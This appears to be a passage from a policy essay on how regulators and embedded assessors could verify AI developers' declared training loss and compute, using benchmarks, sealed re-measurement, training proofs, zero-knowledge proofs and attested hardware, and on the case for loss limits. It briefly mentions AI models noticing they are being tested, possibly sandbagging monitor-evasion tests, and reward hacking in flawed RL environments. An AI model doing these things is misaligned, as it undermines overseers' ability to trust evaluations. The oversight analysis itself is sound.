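Test scores can reveal that a declared loss is false. In the example, a base model with the declared loss of 1.78 should score 67%, but this model scores 75% because its true loss is 1.70. The regulator has to estimate the expected score from other developers' models, with losses measured on the same text, because a curve fitted to this developer's own false losses would hide the gap. Leaked benchmark questions also produce scores that are too high for the loss, so the next step is to repeat the tests with new questions. If the scores stay high, a false declared loss becomes the more likely explanation,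 though a difference in training data could still explain the gap.

A regulator could also compare declared compute with declared scores without relying on the declared loss, using the power law that Krajewski and colleagues found between training budget and accuracy. A false compute figure would still affect the result.

### Comparing them with public models

If developers measure loss on a shared text, outsiders can measure open models on it too. Suppose a company declares 10^26 operations and a loss no better than that of Magic's larger model, which took less than 2 × 10^24. This would imply that the company wasted 98% of its compute. That could be true, since large runs do go wrong, but a regulator might ask to see internal messages showing that staff were concerned about it.

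The regulator can also use an open model to check the developer's measuring software. It asks the developer to measure the model on the shared text, then measures the same model itself. If the results differ, the two sides are using different software or settings. If they agree, the regulator has learned less, because the developer might still measure its own model differently.

For the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic measured on their own private code, outsiders can check only whether the published points look plausible next to the models' public test scores.

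### Measuring a saved checkpoint again

An inspector could make a much stronger check by measuring a saved checkpoint's loss on text that the developer has never seen. Neither side wants to hand over its secrets, so they would do this on a computer with no network connection. The developer would load the model, the inspector would load the text, and only the loss would leave the room. Both sides would then watch as someone wiped the machine.

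The check needs little equipment. If each parameter takes one byte, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of sixteen H100 chips, or two ordinary AI servers. Running again at 40% of top speed, those chips would process a million tokens in about five minutes. Agreeing on the software and inspecting the machines would take far longer.

The inspector also needs to know that the file is the right one. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different code. If a developer declares each checkpoint's hash on the day it saves the checkpoint, it can't swap in a weaker model later. But it could still save a weakened copy that day and declare that copy's hash instead.

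In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on enforcing rules for large training runs, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check developers' declared figures. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. The developer would then have to produce a record of a training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints, that accounts for the fingerprints.

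Inspectors can test such a record by repeating randomly chosen stretches of the training and checking whether each one leads from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer has faked 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeats 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60). If the record of a 10^26 run consists of 10,000 stretches, the repeats take about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.6% of the run. A large developer could provide that much compute, but it is more than Magic used for its whole first model.

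Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested methods of this kind on GPT-2 and found that they caught a wide variety of attacks. One method works because a model memorizes best the text it was trained on most recently. Its loss should be unusually low on the latest text the developer claims to have used, and if it isn't, the developer probably trained on something else. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model, so it is unclear how well the methods work on a frontier run spread over tens of thousands of chips.

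Even a perfect re-measurement can't rule out that the developer weakened the model during training. To check for that, the inspector would have to add the elicitation pass, which can run on the same sealed machine but needs more chips and time.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to model testing. A developer publishes a hash of the model's secret parameters, runs the model on a test, and attaches a proof that a model with this hash produced the results. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the parameters. The team demonstrated the method on real but small models.

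In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a complete pass through a larger language model, with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, a held-out set of a million tokens would need 500 proofs and take about five days. A trillion-parameter model is 77 times larger, so it would take more than a year on the same equipment if proving time grows in proportion to model size. A developer could split the work over many machines, and the methods are improving, but this is still a slow way to confirm one number.

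Proving that a whole training run took place is further from being practical. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters.

A faster alternative is to use special hardware. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of exactly which program they ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used this feature in *Attestable Audits*, a prototype that runs benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The developer's model and the auditor's test both stay secret. The developer and the auditor do have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be acceptable if they are an American company and an American regulator.

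All of these methods prove that a particular model has a particular loss on a particular text, so they are well suited to catching a developer that exaggerates its model's ability. But if the developer has weakened the model on purpose, the proof will still confirm the misleading loss.

### What the assessors inside the companies could do

Outside assessors now work inside both companies that have published their training loss. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

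People with this kind of access could do most of the checks above. They could ask for a base model and measure its loss on their own text. They could also read the training code, compare the declared compute with the company's logs, and ask the researchers who ran the training what happened. To lie about its figures, the company would have to deceive outsiders who regularly spend time with the employees who know the truth.

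Anthropic plans for embedded evaluators to verify safety practices and monitor key metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The three metrics it names are the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of compute, so it is unclear whether the evaluators will also check loss.

Secrecy has also limited what the assessors can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, strongly suspects that the unredacted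 version includes loss figures for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information.

Redaction should be a smaller problem when checking a declared loss. Once a company has published the figure, an assessor can write that its own measurement came within 0.01 of it without giving competitors new information. A large discrepancy would be harder to report because the correct figure would be confidential. The agreement would have to let the assessor say that the declared figure was wrong without giving the correct one.

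The companies can also end these arrangements. A regulator that relied on the assessors would want them to have a legal right of access, or at least want the companies to have to announce any request they refuse.

### Why rival states are harder

Most of these methods would be unreliable between rival states. A Chinese inspector could not go into Anthropic's offices and read the code, nor could an American inspector do so at DeepSeek. The legal penalties for misreporting that Dean and Larsen want would not help either, because no court can punish a foreign government that helps its companies lie.

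A leak would also do more damage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A stolen checkpoint could wipe out that lead in a day. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve the protection of its parameters and the model's alignment. It's hard to imagine the company loading those parameters onto a machine that a foreign inspector had touched.

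The sealed room could still work if both sides trusted the machine. They might buy ordinary servers together, pick some at random to take apart, and use the rest. The two sides could not both rely on a statement signed by the chip, because one of them would suspect the manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs require no trust in anyone's hardware, which makes them more attractive between states than within one country, despite the extra computation they need.

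*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI development, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. The methods overlap so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

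A state can also declare one model truthfully and hide a better one. Measuring the declared model's loss can't reveal the hidden model. Inspectors would first have to account for the country's large clusters of chips, and loss declarations would supplement that work.

### What a loss figure tells competitors

Frontier companies long treated their loss curves as among their most sensitive secrets because, as 机器之心 explains, the curve reflects the quality of a company's data, model design and algorithms. A competitor can learn from a loss figure that a better method exists, even if it can't copy the method, and that helps it decide where to spend money. Any rival that, like Raschka, had been thinking about the future of pretraining could see from OpenAI's curve that pretraining was still improving.

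A curve can also reveal models that nobody outside the company knew about. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Competitors now know roughly what to expect and how long they have to respond.

A loss figure reveals more when it is reported with training compute, because a rival that sees both can work out how far behind its own training recipe is. Regulators want both figures for much the same reason. The details that make a loss figure useful to regulators, such as a shared text and its size in bytes, also make it useful to competitors.

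Companies could keep some of the secret by publishing their loss rounded to the nearest 0.05. Each 0.05 step would cover nearly four months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rounded figures would often leave it unclear who was ahead. The regulator could receive the exact figure in confidence.

Pachocki hesitated over this downside but decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed it. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and linked it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

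*OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that critics suspected OpenAI of using common limits to buy itself time, and that some suggested it rename itself ClosedAI. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that proposes a limit will tend to choose one that suits it. But the published figures are useful to regulators whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

### When the figure becomes a limit

In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects today's methods of checking whether a model is safe to get worse, and models to become more aware of being tested. Besides publication, Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone first uses them.

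Each common limit would hold until developers reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

If the first limit were 0.70 and OpenAI's loss fell from 0.76 at a rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach the limit in four to five months. A developer that overstated its loss by 0.10 could then train for nearly eight months beyond the limit before its declared figure reached 0.70. Small errors also matter more than they did for a voluntary disclosure, because a six-week lead corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.02.

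Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

Kaplan's second drawback is the one that Larsen and colleagues illustrate with the letter Z.

The third is that a limit on pretraining, though meant to make AI safer, would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. A model that learns by succeeding at tasks can learn to cheat at them if the tasks have flaws. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), and that evidence suggests flawed environments were one cause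 of some recent incidents.

A company might also put more effort into post-training even without a limit, since the gains there are large. How much more a limit would shift depends on how much effort pretraining now takes and whether the same people and chips can do either job, and neither company has published that. But it seems hard to dispute that a limit would shift effort toward post-training.

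Kaplan says that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to mitigate these drawbacks. Alongside loss, he would track the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures would fit a proposal by Amodei about the period after a new model finishes training.

Each of these is hard to verify in its own way. An evaluator can rerun ability tests more easily than it can inspect a pretraining corpus, but a developer can hide ability after post-training too. A low score for evading monitors may mean that the model is bad at it or that it didn't try. How much AI speeds up research is the hardest to verify, and it lacks the agreed definition that loss has. METR studied that question with deep access at Anthropic and still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,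 and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

### Algorithms that wait behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, with reservations. Their main worry is unused algorithmic progress, which they call an overhang. A limit stops a company from training a better base model, but its researchers can keep finding better methods, and have a reason to. If training efficiency triples each year and the limit lasts two years, a company could train a model with nine times the effective compute on the same chips when the limit ends. Spies or a leak could also pass the methods to a developer that never accepted the limit.

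Other ways to slow AI down also store up progress. A cap on the share of compute a company spends on research leaves it with chips it can switch back to research later. A deployment lag, which makes a company wait some months before using a new model, leaves it with abilities it hasn't used yet. Pachocki's limit would store up less progress than a cap on general ability, because post-training could continue.

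The same freedom limits what it would achieve. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That AI could then most likely build even smarter ones without crossing the limit.

They would still accept the limit. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained from the limit, and a regulator could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it at once. They expect people to notice the worst cheating, after which the companies could improve the standard. They think a limit on loss is more likely to give the companies a standard to which they could add others than to take attention away from better measures.

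They want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, and point out that Pachocki's post doesn't name one. They think such a body could easily put together a shared dataset. They would be much more in favour of the agreement if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on loss, because it would cover thousands of small experiments rather than a few large models. Finding those experiments would require Dean and Larsen's logs.

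In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which does not cover loss limits, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that a cap on research compute is about as good as a deployment lag or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has lasting benefits. An auditor would need to see a company's job logs to enforce the cap, and know which models its staff were using to enforce the lag. A loss limit is less intrusive than either if companies are honest, since one measurement on shared text would show whether a model was over the limit. If a company is trying to cheat, enforcing a loss limit requires auditors who can read the training code and recognize unusual choices of data.
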